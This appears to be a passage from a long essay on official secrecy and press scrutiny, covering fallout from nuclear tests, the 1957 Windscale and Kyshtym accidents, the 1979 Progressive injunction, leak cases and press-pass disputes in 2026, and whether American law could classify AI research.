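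Congress took longer to examine fallout in public. Chet Holifield, the Joint Committee's vice-chairman, had remarked of Bravo that "you might say it was out of control", but that same year officials were still relying on the committee to keep bad news quiet. In 1957 Holifield led long public hearings on fallout, and the committee held more in 1959. Government scientists and their critics testified and disagreed about whether small doses did harm. The hearings were much more useful to reporters than a leak because the testimony was sworn, quotable and legal to print, and experts often contradicted each other.

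Fallout was also unusual among military secrets because it reached the public directly, and people could measure it themselves. By November 1954, iodine-131 from the Pacific tests had been found in thyroid glands across the United States. The US Weather Bureau found that, outside the tropics, more fallout from that spring's tests had landed on the American Southwest than anywhere else, five times as much as on Japan. Sales of Geiger counters had jumped after the Lucky Dragon returned home. In St Louis, a group of scientists and residents began in 1958 to collect children's baby teeth and measure their strontium-90, which the body stores in bone and teeth as it does calcium. A Missouri newspaper could now report on fallout without a source in Yaizu or in the commission. Each new nuclear test also gave people a reason to measure again, which is one reason this story did not go through the quick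 decline Downs described.

### Testing goes underground

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty and did not stop until 1992, but press and public interest in testing declined.

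The drop in coverage was partly reasonable. People had been afraid of strontium in their children's milk, and the treaty dealt with most of that problem. But the arms race that the scientists had also warned about continued, and nearly everything that had kept it in the news was gone. An explosion under the Nevada desert usually left nothing in the rain for citizens to measure and harmed no fishermen on whose behalf a foreign government could protest. Congress had less to hold hearings about, and many of the officials and scientists who had opposed atmospheric tests could regard the treaty as a victory. These changes came at once, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. Tighter censorship is the least likely explanation, because the commission had been trying to keep secrets throughout the years of heavy coverage.

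The islanders also lost public attention, although some of their islands stayed uninhabitable for years. Access to documents that might have revived their story has been unreliable. The US government declassified many papers on the Marshall Islands tests in the 1990s, then reclassified some of them in the early 2000s under a law passed after a scare about leaked weapons data. In 2013 a large Energy Department collection on the islands disappeared from the web during a government shutdown. The exact reason the designers misjudged Bravo's yield was still classified in 2014, according to the National Security Archive. The plants that made the warheads were also contaminating land and rivers inside the United States, but they did not become national news until 1988.

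## Two accidents at weapons plants in autumn 1957, Windscale and Kyshtym

Two factories that made plutonium for nuclear weapons had serious accidents within eleven days of each other in 1957, while newspapers were still arguing about fallout from weapons tests. On 29 September a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet Union's biggest plutonium factory, in the Ural Mountains. On 10 October workers at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, found one of the reactors on fire. British newspapers covered the fire within days, and the government published an account of it within a month but kept the full report secret for 30 years. Soviet newspapers printed nothing about the explosion, and foreigners heard little more than rumours until 1976.

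### A reactor fire and a milk ban

Windscale had two reactors, called piles, each a stack of graphite with uranium in channels running through it. Fans blew cooling air through the channels and out of 400-foot chimneys. The graphite stored energy from the neutrons that hit it, and the operators periodically released this energy by letting the pile warm up at low power. Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, told Parliament that the operators had heated one pile a second time, too soon and too fast (Hansard, 1957). He said that at least one cartridge inside it then failed and its contents slowly oxidised, leading to a fire that staff discovered on the afternoon of 10 October. Workers pushed fuel out of the core with sledgehammers and scaffolding poles. The next morning they turned on the water, despite the risk of an explosion.

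Filters in the chimney caught much of the radioactivity, but iodine-131 escaped and settled on grass, and cows that ate the grass passed it into their milk. Iodine collects in the thyroid gland and is most dangerous to children. Nobody had set a safe limit for it in milk, so Windscale's health staff agreed on 0.1 microcuries per litre. Samples from around the nearest village contained 0.8. Batten, in *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation*, describes how police and the Milk Marketing Board woke farmers to warn them. By 15 October the ban on milk sales covered 200 square miles and about 600 farms. Most farms could sell milk again on 29 October, but some on the coast had to wait until 23 November. Farmers lost about three million litres of milk and received £50,000 in compensation.

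The milk ban made it impossible to keep the accident secret. The authorities could hardly tell 600 farmers to pour away their milk without giving a reason, and the farmers could complain to their union, local newspaper and member of Parliament.

### What British newspapers printed

The Times of 14 October called the fire a "mishap" and reported that radiation levels outside the plant were "very small and not dangerous". It also reported the chief medical officer's assurance that only a few employees had radioactive material on them and that soap and water had cleaned most of them. Jenkins (2007), in *Fifty years on, the deadly legacy of Britain's worst nuclear accident*, also in The Times, calls such reports "absurdly stiff" in hindsight. Other media were less restrained. Pathe News' *Atomic Milk* (1957), a cinema newsreel, showed the emergency on 21 October, and national television broadcast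 pictures of a local cow labelled "radioactive cow".

Neither the calm reports nor the alarming ones did much to test the official account. The anarchist weekly Freedom came closer than most on 19 October, when it warned that the full harm was "not yet known, or not yet admitted". But the same article repeated the claim that the wind had carried most of the escaping dust out to sea. According to Jenkins, one radioactive plume had crossed Lancashire and Yorkshire and reached London and Belgium on 11 October. Pearce (2018), in *Lies About Nuclear Weapons Changed the Way We Think*, says that the cloud's path was a state secret and that the story about the sea was a lie. Freedom had no radiation readings of its own, unlike the Japanese newspapers that had a biophysicist at the fish market in 1954.

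Chapman Pincher of the Daily Express was probably the best-informed reporter. On 29 October he wrote that the burned pile was beyond repair and that its loss would cut Britain's output of atom bombs by a third. *Cause Believed To Be Known* (1957), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, carried his report. This information was much closer to a military secret than any news about milk, and it appeared before the government had published anything from its inquiry.

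Accounts differ on how alarmed people near the plant were. Windscale's medical officer later joked that alarm had varied inversely with the square of the distance from London. But Frank Anderson, the local MP, told the Commons that local people had completely lost confidence in how the authorities were handling the accident, and that they had heard about it many hours late. Lord Rea, who lived close by, said that farmers had not panicked, but he also had a letter from a pensioner who did not dare cut a cabbage in the garden.

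### Penney's report and the White Paper

The Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale, announced an inquiry on 15 October. Sir William Penney, who led the Authority's weapons group, chaired it. His committee sat at Windscale from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits, according to the abstract of *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017), which reproduces its findings. The committee reported on 26 October.

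On 29 October Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the opposition, asked the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to consider publishing Penney's report or holding an independent inquiry. George Brown, another Labour MP, objected that Penney was too close to the secret work. According to Hansard, Macmillan replied that the report had reached him only that morning and was "not very easy for a layman to follow". Lorna Arnold, Britain's official nuclear historian, later found Macmillan's copy in the Downing Street files. She told Barnaby (1998), in *No stranger to fall-out*, that he had written notes in red on every page.

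On 8 November the government published a White Paper, an official document presented to Parliament. Macmillan described it as an attempt to give the country the "fullest possible information". It contained a less technical version of Penney's findings on the cause, his committee's full account of the steps taken to protect workers and the public, and comments by the Medical Research Council. It also gave the Authority's view of who was responsible and explained why the new nuclear power stations could not have the same accident. Macmillan wrote in it that publishing the original report "would not be in the national interest", because it was a technical document about a defence installation, so readers of the White Paper knew that a fuller report existed.

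Thirty years later, the government opened its files. They showed that Macmillan had ordered the rewriting after members of the Authority expressed concern about Penney's findings, and that officials had tried hard to get back every copy of the original. Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reported both facts in January 1988, but its statement that the true extent of the accident had been "covered up until now" goes too far. The public had known a good deal since 1957:

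| Subject | What the public could learn in November 1957 | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The second heating came too soon and too fast, and the pile's instruments were inadequate | The full technical report in 1988, and a 234-page transcript of the evidence later still |
| Blame | Staff had made errors of judgement, which the Authority put down to its own weak organisation | Arnold's conclusion that the fire was "an accident waiting to happen" and that the government had blamed the staff unfairly |
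| Harm to health | The Medical Research Council thought harm to anybody "in the highest degree unlikely" | Estimates of the cancers caused, from dozens (Los Angeles Times) to hundreds (Jenkins) |
| Reason for withholding the report | It described a defence installation | Ministers feared how Americans would react |

The table includes the transcript because *The Windscale Incident*, a University of Cambridge note for physics students, sets them the exercise of writing their own report from it. A reporter in 1957 could not have done this, because he could read the committee's conclusion but not what the 37 witnesses had said or where they had contradicted each other.

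### Why the Americans mattered

Britain and the United States had worked on the atomic bomb together during the war, but the Americans ended the partnership in 1946. Macmillan was about to restore it when the pile caught fire. According to Arnold, he feared the accident would help Americans who still opposed working with the British. The Authority's secretary, Mark Baker, confirmed this in 1988, saying that the instructions had come "from a high political level" and mainly concerned the effect of full disclosure on American opinion.

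But a visiting American atomic energy team had received information from the original inquiry. Robin Cook, then a Labour spokesman, complained that ministers had trusted the Americans with facts they would not share with the British public. Macmillan's behaviour makes more sense if he worried more about American politicians than American engineers. The visitors could keep what they learned about the fire to themselves, whereas opponents of the partnership could quote a published report that criticised the Authority's organisation. The two countries signed their agreement on nuclear weapons in 1958, and it is still in force.

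The stated security reason may still have been true. The pile did make plutonium for bombs, and sharing a document with an ally is different from letting Soviet engineers read it. Arnold thought the Authority's secrecy was understandable, though overdone, after spies such as Klaus Fuchs had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. But the government could have cut any real secret about the pile's design from the report and left in the criticism of management. Macmillan used "the national interest" to cover both military secrets and embarrassment in front of an ally, and readers of the White Paper could not tell them apart.

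### Did the 1988 papers add anything?

A few weeks after the files opened, Paul Flynn, a Labour MP, asked what the new information meant for nuclear policy. Michael Spicer, a junior energy minister, answered that the records contained no information on the fire's causes or effects "that was not already in the public domain", according to Hansard (1988).

This was largely true of the immediate cause. Lord Mills had told the House of Lords on 21 November 1957 that the committee blamed the second heating, and in July 1958 the government published a further White Paper on the technical lessons (Hansard, 1958). The public also had data on contamination near the plant. The Authority's scientists described their measurements in detail in a paper at a United Nations conference in 1958, which Dunster later republished in *District Surveys following the Windscale Incident, October 1957*.

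Spicer, however, was only comparing the files with what people knew in 1988, after three decades of research and argument, not with what the government had told them in 1957. The pile had also been making polonium-210, a radioactive metal used in bomb triggers, and some of it escaped in the fire. The polonium received little public attention until 1983, when a critic pointed out that an official estimate of the cancers had left it out. It was therefore "in the public domain" by 1988, but not because of the White Paper.

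The answer also covered only causes and effects. It left out the main news in the files, which was the rewriting, the recall of copies and the concern about the Americans. Weak organisation was arguably a cause that had already been made public, since the White Paper mentioned it in a phrase, but that phrase gave reporters much less to investigate than a report that identified the missing instructions and instruments.

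### Scrutiny after the White Paper

Press interest continued for a time after publication. In early December Pincher reported that the scientists' union had asked Macmillan to correct "monstrous inaccuracies" in the official account. The union said that the scientist whom the report held responsible for the fatal decision was not present when it was made, and that nobody had yet found the main cause, according to The Press' *Accident at Windscale* (1957). On 5 January the Sunday Express printed a farmers' representative's claims that fallout had made cattle infertile, which a medical officer at Windscale called superstition. Batten notes that the Authority employed nearly everybody who could have given expert evidence, so the newspaper had little more than the two men's conflicting claims.

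The best piece of scrutiny came in March 1958, when the Manchester Guardian's scientific correspondent used an official's figure to work out something that officials had not said. Sir John Cockcroft, a leading atomic scientist, had mentioned in a lecture that about three tons of uranium had burned. The correspondent assumed that at least a tenth of one per cent of the metal consisted of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms. That made three kilograms, at least ten times as much as an ordinary atomic bomb produces. The Press's *Windscale Atom Accident* (1958) relayed his conclusion that if a tenth of the radioactivity had left the chimney, Cumberland had received about as much as from one small bomb. Comparing weights is crude, because fresh debris from a bomb is far more radioactive per gram than old reactor fuel. The correspondent also assumed that only iodine had escaped.

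In Parliament, the White Paper eased the controversy much sooner. On 8 November Gaitskell, who ten days earlier had called for publication or a new inquiry, asked only whether later reports would be published. In the Lords debate on 21 November, Viscount Stonehaven praised the White Paper as exemplary and saw no attempt at "whitewashing", according to Hansard. Another peer called the fire a small accident. Lord Lawson, who had opened the debate, wanted to let bygones be bygones.

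Ministers could now answer questions by referring to the White Paper. When an MP asked about radioactivity in Cumberland on 11 November, the whole answer in Hansard was a reminder that the White Paper set out the effects. The next day Anderson asked why the public had waited almost 24 hours for a warning. Macmillan said the White Paper made clear that radioactivity in the air and on the ground had never come near a dangerous level. When Anderson tried again on 28 November, Macmillan replied that he was sure Anderson had "studied the White Paper carefully". Anderson's question about the delay was reasonable, because the police had received a warning of a possible emergency shortly after midnight on the night of the fire.

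Some official statements that a radiation scientist could easily have corrected went unchallenged. Viscount Hailsham, a senior minister, told the House of Lords that the danger from iodine lasted only 24 hours after a cow last ate contaminated grass because iodine "decays so quickly". Iodine-131 takes eight days to lose half its radioactivity, and some farms were still under the milk ban when he spoke. The peer who had raised the matter said he was quite prepared to accept the statement.

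### Kyshtym and nineteen years of silence

The Soviet accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because the city that served the plutonium factory, now called Ozersk, was not on public maps. Ozersk was a closed city that nobody could enter without permission, and the existence of the weapons complex was a military secret.

About a week after the explosion, army trucks came to Satlykovo, a village of a few hundred people where a strange dark cloud had come down. Soldiers told the villagers to undress, gave them other clothes and ordered them onto the trucks without any possessions, even banknotes. The soldiers demolished the 75 houses and shot the cattle and pets. Pearce, who visited the site 60 years later, writes that the soldiers gave no explanation and may not have known the reason themselves. A ten-month-old girl who was in the garden when the cloud arrived had died within hours,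 and he thinks fallout was the most likely cause.

The villagers had seen at least as much as the farmers of Cumberland, but they could not get it reported. They did not know what had exploded, and no newspaper in the country could print the story without the state's approval. Soviet reporters could not start investigating the explosion, so the state did not need to order them to stop. People farther away, along the Techa River, had been drinking water contaminated with waste from the same factory since the early 1950s. Their doctors kept secret records of the effects on their health and did not tell them.

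Vague reports of a Soviet nuclear accident appeared in Western newspapers in 1958 but led to no further reporting. The story broke in November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the disaster in an article for New Scientist. He had assumed that Western specialists already knew of it. Sir John Hill, chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which had run Windscale, dismissed the story as rubbish. Soon afterwards Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel, described driving through the area in 1960, past empty land without villages and road signs telling drivers to keep their windows shut and not to stop.

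Medvedev then looked for proof in Soviet scientific journals. Soviet censors had kept the accident out of the newspapers but had let biologists publish studies of fish, plants and animals living in the places it contaminated. The studies didn't say where these places were or how they had become radioactive, but the lakes were far too big for a deliberate experiment. Medvedev worked out the region from the species in the studies, and when the contamination had begun from the dates of the measurements. He published the results as a book in 1979. American government scientists who went through the same literature also concluded that there had been a major accident, although they disagreed with him about some details. The Soviet government admitted the explosion in 1989.

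The United States government had received reports of the accident years earlier, which the CIA released in 1977 after a request from an American anti-nuclear group. Critics suspected the agency of keeping quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. It may also have wanted to protect its informants or have been unsure what had happened, and the papers do not show which reason mattered most. It is less clear how much the British government knew, and Hill may not have known about the accident. A Western reporter who heard a rumour of it in 1958 could not get either side in the Cold War to confirm it.

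### A summary compared with silence

The Soviet government hid nearly everything about Kyshtym for 19 years, while the British government, having published a White Paper on Windscale, had only some details and motives left to hide. But silence works only for a government that controls every newspaper and can empty a village without explanation. If Macmillan had published nothing, he would still have faced the milk ban, angry MPs and Pincher's reporting.

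In a country with a free press, a published summary can satisfy much of the demand for information, which silence cannot. On 29 October British reporters could simply write that the government had a report and would not show it to anyone. After 8 November they had to explain why the published version was not good enough, which required knowing what was missing. When a government has said nothing, any leak is a sensation, as Medvedev's passing remark was. A leak that adds to a published account has to be surprising enough to justify going back to a subject that readers think they already know about.

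The White Paper was also mostly accurate, which made it more effective than American officials' denials after the Castle Bravo test. Reporters could disprove those denials with a radiation meter or a map. A reporter who checked the White Paper's account of the second heating would have found it correct and had less reason to doubt the rest. Omissions are much harder to discover than lies, especially when, as Macmillan told the Commons, all the real experts worked in one way or another for the Authority.

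Two accidents cannot prove that this pattern is general. Other things drew attention away from Windscale that autumn, including the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union had launched six days before the fire. The milk ban, the most visible sign of the accident, also ended. Bennett's theory that the press follows disputes among officials would also predict less scrutiny once the opposition was satisfied, but the opposition was satisfied largely because it had the White Paper. The next big occasion to return to the story came in January 1988, a year after Macmillan's death, when the files were opened on a date fixed by the government's own rules.

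## The Progressive case of 1979 and the American law on publishing secrets

Harold Macmillan could withhold Penney's report on Windscale because it belonged to his own government. American law on nuclear weapons goes further. Restricted Data, the legal category that covered the chemistry of Castle Bravo's ash, is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone who has never worked for the government or seen classified material. The US government has gone to court only once to stop a publication on this ground, when it sued The Progressive, a small Wisconsin magazine, in 1979. It won an injunction but dropped the case before an appeal court could rule, so nobody knows how far the power extends. The question matters again because some people want to treat AI research the same way.

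### Howard Morland's article

Howard Morland, an activist, thought secrecy about the hydrogen bomb kept the public out of decisions about it. He had no security clearance, but he worked out an account of how the bomb functioned by reading published material, interviewing people and visiting weapons plants. The Progressive, a left-wing monthly, planned to print it as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". When a draft reached the Department of Energy, which ran the weapons programme, officials objected that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued.

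The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Morland's use of public sources made no difference under the Act, although it gave the magazine a good argument that publication would do no new harm.

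Robert Warren, a federal judge, temporarily halted publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 28 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But it contained ideas he could not find in public sources, and he thought they might help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner. He saw no reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, and press freedom would be useless to the people killed.

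This is a serious argument, but it seems to have no clear limit, because almost any restriction looks minor next to thermonuclear war, however small the chance that the article would contribute to one. Warren could not estimate that chance himself and had to choose between the sworn statements of rival experts.

In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports containing information similar to the article's on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, set out his own deductions in a letter to a senator. The Press Connection, a Madison newspaper, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government abandoned its case the next day. The appeal court dismissed the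 case on 1 October, and The Progressive published in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an encyclopedia entry.

The injunction delayed the article by about half a year. It also showed foreign weapons designers that an amateur in the United States was close enough to the truth for the government to sue him.

### The test from the Pentagon Papers

Eight years earlier, the Nixon administration had tried to stop The New York Times and The Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three. Its short joint opinion held only that the government bore a heavy burden in justifying a prior restraint and had not met it. Lawyers usually quote a test from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which one other justice joined. Stewart asked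 whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat AI regulation, attributes these words to the whole court, which makes the rule look firmer than it is.

Warren held that the government had met Stewart's test, but he applied it loosely, because an article that might save some country an unknown amount of time does not "surely" cause damage, and the damage would hardly be immediate. He also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which described events from three to twenty years earlier and from which the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment. Most important to him, Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing nuclear weapons data, whereas the Nixon administration had no such law to rely on.

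The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit disposed of *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) with the single word "dismissed", so no higher court has decided whether Congress can pass a statute that makes a prior restraint easier to obtain, whether the government can forbid people to publish what they have deduced from public sources, or whether a small chance of an enormous disaster counts as "direct" damage. Warren's opinion does not bind other judges, but the born-secret rule remains in force.

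Prosecutors have hardly used the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy provisions since. Mark and Scher explain that a trial can expose more secrets than the original leak, and that officials often prefer to deal with leakers administratively. When the FBI arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for giving Israel documents that included nuclear weapons data, prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than with violating the Act.

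### Technical detail and the facts of an incident

Morland's article was almost entirely technical detail, meaning information that would help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack. Most reporting on accidents covers what happened, who was harmed, whom the authorities warned and what they did. American secrecy law has no general rule that separates these two kinds of information, but two of Warren's reasons do. He thought people could debate nuclear policy without knowing how the bomb worked. That reasoning doesn't extend to the news that fallout had burned fishermen, which people needed in order to debate fallout. He also treated the Pentagon Papers as less dangerous partly because they were history, and any account of an accident is history too, even a recent one.

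Some information belongs to both kinds, as the list of elements in Bravo's ash did. Similarly, a report on a computer break-in that names the victim and the weakness may show other attackers where to attack. That danger mostly ends once somebody has repaired the weakness, so it justifies delaying some details for days or weeks but not hiding the break-in for years.

The government's legal arguments reach the facts of an incident to very different degrees:

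| Legal argument | What the government relies on | Reach over incident facts |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | The subject: nuclear weapons and nuclear material | Unclear. Data on the "utilization" of weapons could include whom a test injured, but no court has ruled on this |
| Injunction before publication | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Slight, because the event is over. An operation or attack still under way is the main exception |
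| Espionage Act of 1917 | Disclosure of information relating to national defence | Wide. It can apply to a failed mission as well as to a weapon design |
| Press passes | Control over who enters government buildings | Potentially complete, since officials can exclude reporters without showing that anything was secret |

Mark and Scher quote Morland's later complaint that born secrecy covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture, and so denies First Amendment protection to discussion of the one policy that has ever put the country's survival at risk. He was reading the Act literally. In practice, Americans have argued about nuclear strategy for decades without prosecution, but they have relied more on the government's restraint than on any court ruling.

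The Pentagon Papers decision protects newspapers against orders that stop publication. It gives them much less protection against punishment afterwards, and some of the justices who voted for the newspapers suggested that prosecutors could still charge them. It does not protect a reporter's sources. In 2026 the government mostly pursued the sources rather than the publishers.

### Leak cases and searches of reporters in 2026

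Three Espionage Act cases from 2026 concern information that reached journalists, and in each of them prosecutors charged the alleged source.

The first defendant was Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones, a Pentagon contractor accused of sending secrets to Hannah Natanson of The Washington Post. He has pleaded not guilty to five counts of transmitting defence information and one of keeping it (Cole, *Judge bars Justice Department from searching through devices seized*, 2026). On 5 October prosecutors charged James Comey, a former FBI director, over a disclosure to The New York Times ten years earlier. His lawyers say he is innocent and want the case dismissed (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information*, 2026). Later that month the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor accused of passing intelligence reports to his girlfriend, Aída Chávez, who publishes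 a newsletter. The head of the Justice Department's national security division said Brinksman had gone far outside his duties to get some of the country's "most closely held secrets" (quoted in The Straits Times, *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend’s Substack*, 2026).

The government argues in these cases that people with clearances promise to keep secrets, and that if each of them could decide which ones the public deserved to know, there would soon be no secrets left. Critics reply that the Act treats a whistleblower much like a spy. *Espionage Act* (2026), by Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns for journalists, calls the law vague and too broad. It notes that Chávez's articles concerned Israel's relationship with the American military and intelligence services, a matter of obvious public interest. Both arguments can be right, since an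 intelligence report may contain something the public ought to know and also reveal how the agency learned it.

Reporters face searches and subpoenas even when they are not charged with a crime. On 14 January FBI agents searched Natanson's home in Virginia and took her phone, two laptops, a recorder, a hard drive and her watch, although she was not under investigation. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the aim was to catch someone whose leaks posed "a grave risk" to national security. Natanson's lawyers said the seizure had cut her off from more than 1,000 sources.

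William Porter, the magistrate judge who had approved the search, ruled on 24 February that the court would examine the devices itself and let the government keep only what the warrant covered. He refused to order their immediate return because they might hold top secret material. But he objected that prosecutors had not mentioned the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which restricts the seizure of work materials from journalists who are not suspects. The omission had "seriously undermined" his confidence in the government, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks DOJ from searching Washington Post reporter's phone and laptop*. By then, Natanson had been without her notes for almost six weeks.

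The Justice Department has also tried to make reporters identify their sources. In June it withdrew grand jury subpoenas to reporters at two newspapers after they challenged the demands in court, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ backtracks on exceedingly rare move against journalists* (2026), which cites the Post. But it also subpoenaed Matthew Cole, a freelance journalist who is still fighting the demand.

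Cole had helped report a Times article on a failed mission by Navy commandos in North Korea in 2019. *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026) says this may also be the article behind the year's most important ruling on the subject, though the court's records are sealed. The article contained both kinds of information, describing the commandos' secret objective and reporting that they had killed unarmed North Koreans.

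In that leak investigation, a district judge had ordered LinkedIn to hand over 18 months of records showing whom a group of journalists had contacted. On 10 November the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, ruled unanimously that the order was far too broad. The journalists had published nearly 1,000 stories in that time. TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records* reports that fewer than 5 percent of them appeared related to the leak, so the order would have exposed many sources who had nothing to do with it.

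LinkedIn had asked the court to cancel the order, but the court sent it back for the district judge to narrow, and said that she had been right to give the government considerable latitude. Prosecutors can probably still look for the one source they want. But the opinion, by Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson III, directly addresses embarrassing facts. In a passage quoted in *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists’ records* (Tameez, 2026), Wilkinson wrote that a government will often prefer to keep its actions unexamined, and that "this does not confer upon government the right to silence". A reporter covering an accident could cite that sentence, but it would be less useful to the engineer who had told the reporter about the accident.

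Campaigners have proposed two changes to federal law. The PRESS Act would stop federal agencies and courts from forcing journalists or their technology providers to reveal sources, and the Ellsberg Act would change the Espionage Act to protect people who take part in public-interest reporting. Congress came close to passing the PRESS Act in 2024. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New Congress must prioritize press freedom* (2026) called for both.

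### Press passes at the Pentagon and the White House

In 2025 the Pentagon told reporters to promise not to publish or ask for information it had not authorised for release. Dozens of news organisations gave up their passes instead. The New York Times sued, and a federal judge found the policy unconstitutional. In March 2026 the Pentagon closed the press workspace and required escorts for reporters inside the building, and in April a judge struck down these rules too, according to TheWrap's *Hegseth Dodges Impeachment Questions, Only Calls on Conservative Outlets*. In July an appeal court voted 2–1 to let the escort rule operate while the case continued. At the appeal hearing on 16 November, one judge told the Pentagon's lawyers that the department had "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing", according to Dreid's *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'* (2026).

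The government's legal argument matters more than the escorts. Its lawyers argued that a journalist who asks for non-public information from someone legally obliged to withhold it is soliciting a crime, and that the First Amendment does not protect this. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told reporters in April to "think twice" about the lives they affected by publishing classified information. Seth Stern of the Freedom of the Press Foundation replied that the solicitation argument would have made countless Pulitzer-winning reporters criminals (Common Dreams, 2026). Under the government's argument, a reporter who asked whether anybody had been hurt in an accident would be soliciting a crime if the person asked had a legal duty to keep that secret.

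On 18 September 2026, President Trump banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House grounds for what he called their constant fake news. The ban affected 78 journalists, and the outlets sued on 21 September. The next day, the White House press office sent them lists of articles that it said had threatened national security or spread falsehoods. In court, the Justice Department called access "a privilege, not a right" and said the president had compelling reasons to restrict it, including the protection of classified information. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The ‘national security’ panic button* warns that if courts accepted this argument, the government could punish news organisations for publishing leaks.

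Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, temporarily restored the passes on 24 September. CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump's ban on CNN, MS NOW and Politico* quotes him as writing that nothing in the record from before the lawsuit suggested that national security was the motive for the ban. On 13 October he issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the ban had probably violated the outlets' rights to free speech and due process. Journalists without White House passes had written most of the listed articles, and one Politico story came from a press call that the White House had organised, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump's White House ban targeting CNN, MS NOW and Politico*.

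According to Hindustan Times' *White House media ban lifted*, Kelly added that the government is not powerless "when its true aim is to protect national security". He could easily reject the security argument because Trump had repeatedly given a different motive in public. An administration that cited security from the start and said nothing about bad coverage would be much harder to beat in court.

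The government appealed on 14 October. The injunction remains in force but does not settle who may join the small pool of reporters that follows the president into the Oval Office and onto Air Force One, and CNN was still missing its turns there in November. In June 2025 an appeal court let the White House exclude the Associated Press from such spaces for the time being, reasoning that the president may choose his guests there, even by viewpoint. Kelly heard arguments about the pool on 2 December but did not rule that day. According to IBTimes UK's *'Severe Retaliation'*, he doubted that who was in the room much affected what the public learned. That may be true of photographs, but it is less true of questions, because a reporter who has spent months on a story will ask different ones from one who has not.

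On the day of the ban, CNN reported that an error-filled Pentagon memo, produced partly by AI, had nearly led to a military clash with China. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The president who cried ‘national security’* argues that stories like this explain why the administration wanted the outlets gone. The timing suggests a connection but proves little, since Trump complained about the outlets' coverage in general.

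### Could Congress make AI research born secret?

No American law makes AI research secret from the moment it is created. The government can classify work that it does, pays for or controls, and can decline to publish its own findings, as it did in 2026 when it withdrew AI test results from publication. Classifying what a private company or university discovers with its own money would almost certainly take an act of Congress.

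Mark and Scher think classifying dangerous AI research is sound policy, which makes their doubts about its legality more convincing. They argue that research papers are speech, so an order forbidding their publication would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. Classifying a paper would not by itself create a prior restraint. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the Times published them, and the restraint began only when the government went to court.

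The government would then have to meet something like Stewart's test. In 1979 everyone in the courtroom knew what hydrogen bombs could do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had caused no comparable destruction, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint because of a speculative danger, even one to human survival. A government lawyer would have more evidence to offer now, especially about attacks on computer systems. A judge who reasoned as Warren did might accept it, since Warren's comparison of the two mistakes applies to any catastrophe that experts testify is possible.

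The answer also depends on what the law tries to restrict. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that restricted his publishing of an encryption program. A district court and then an appeal panel ruled that source code written for people to read is speech. The appeal court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so here too no higher court settled the question. Mark and Scher infer that training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, are probably protected speech. They think a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces, probably are not, because they instruct a machine and nobody reads them to learn an idea.

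Congress could therefore control the release of models more easily than the publication of research. A licensing system for releases would still be a prior restraint if courts regarded models as speech, but courts accept such systems if the agency follows clear standards and decides quickly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher also cite a 2010 Supreme Court decision that let the government ban training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack. This suggests that courts demand less evidence of immediate harm when a rule restricts help to dangerous people than when it blocks publication.

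Enforcement would probably be harder than it was in 1979. Warren's injunction failed because one hobbyist could reach similar conclusions by himself. AI researchers work for competing companies in several countries and often discover similar methods within months of each other. An American injunction would not bind a laboratory in China. But an injunction could still keep a working attack tool out of circulation until the people at risk had repaired their systems. A court would find such a short order much easier to justify than a permanent ban on a field of research.

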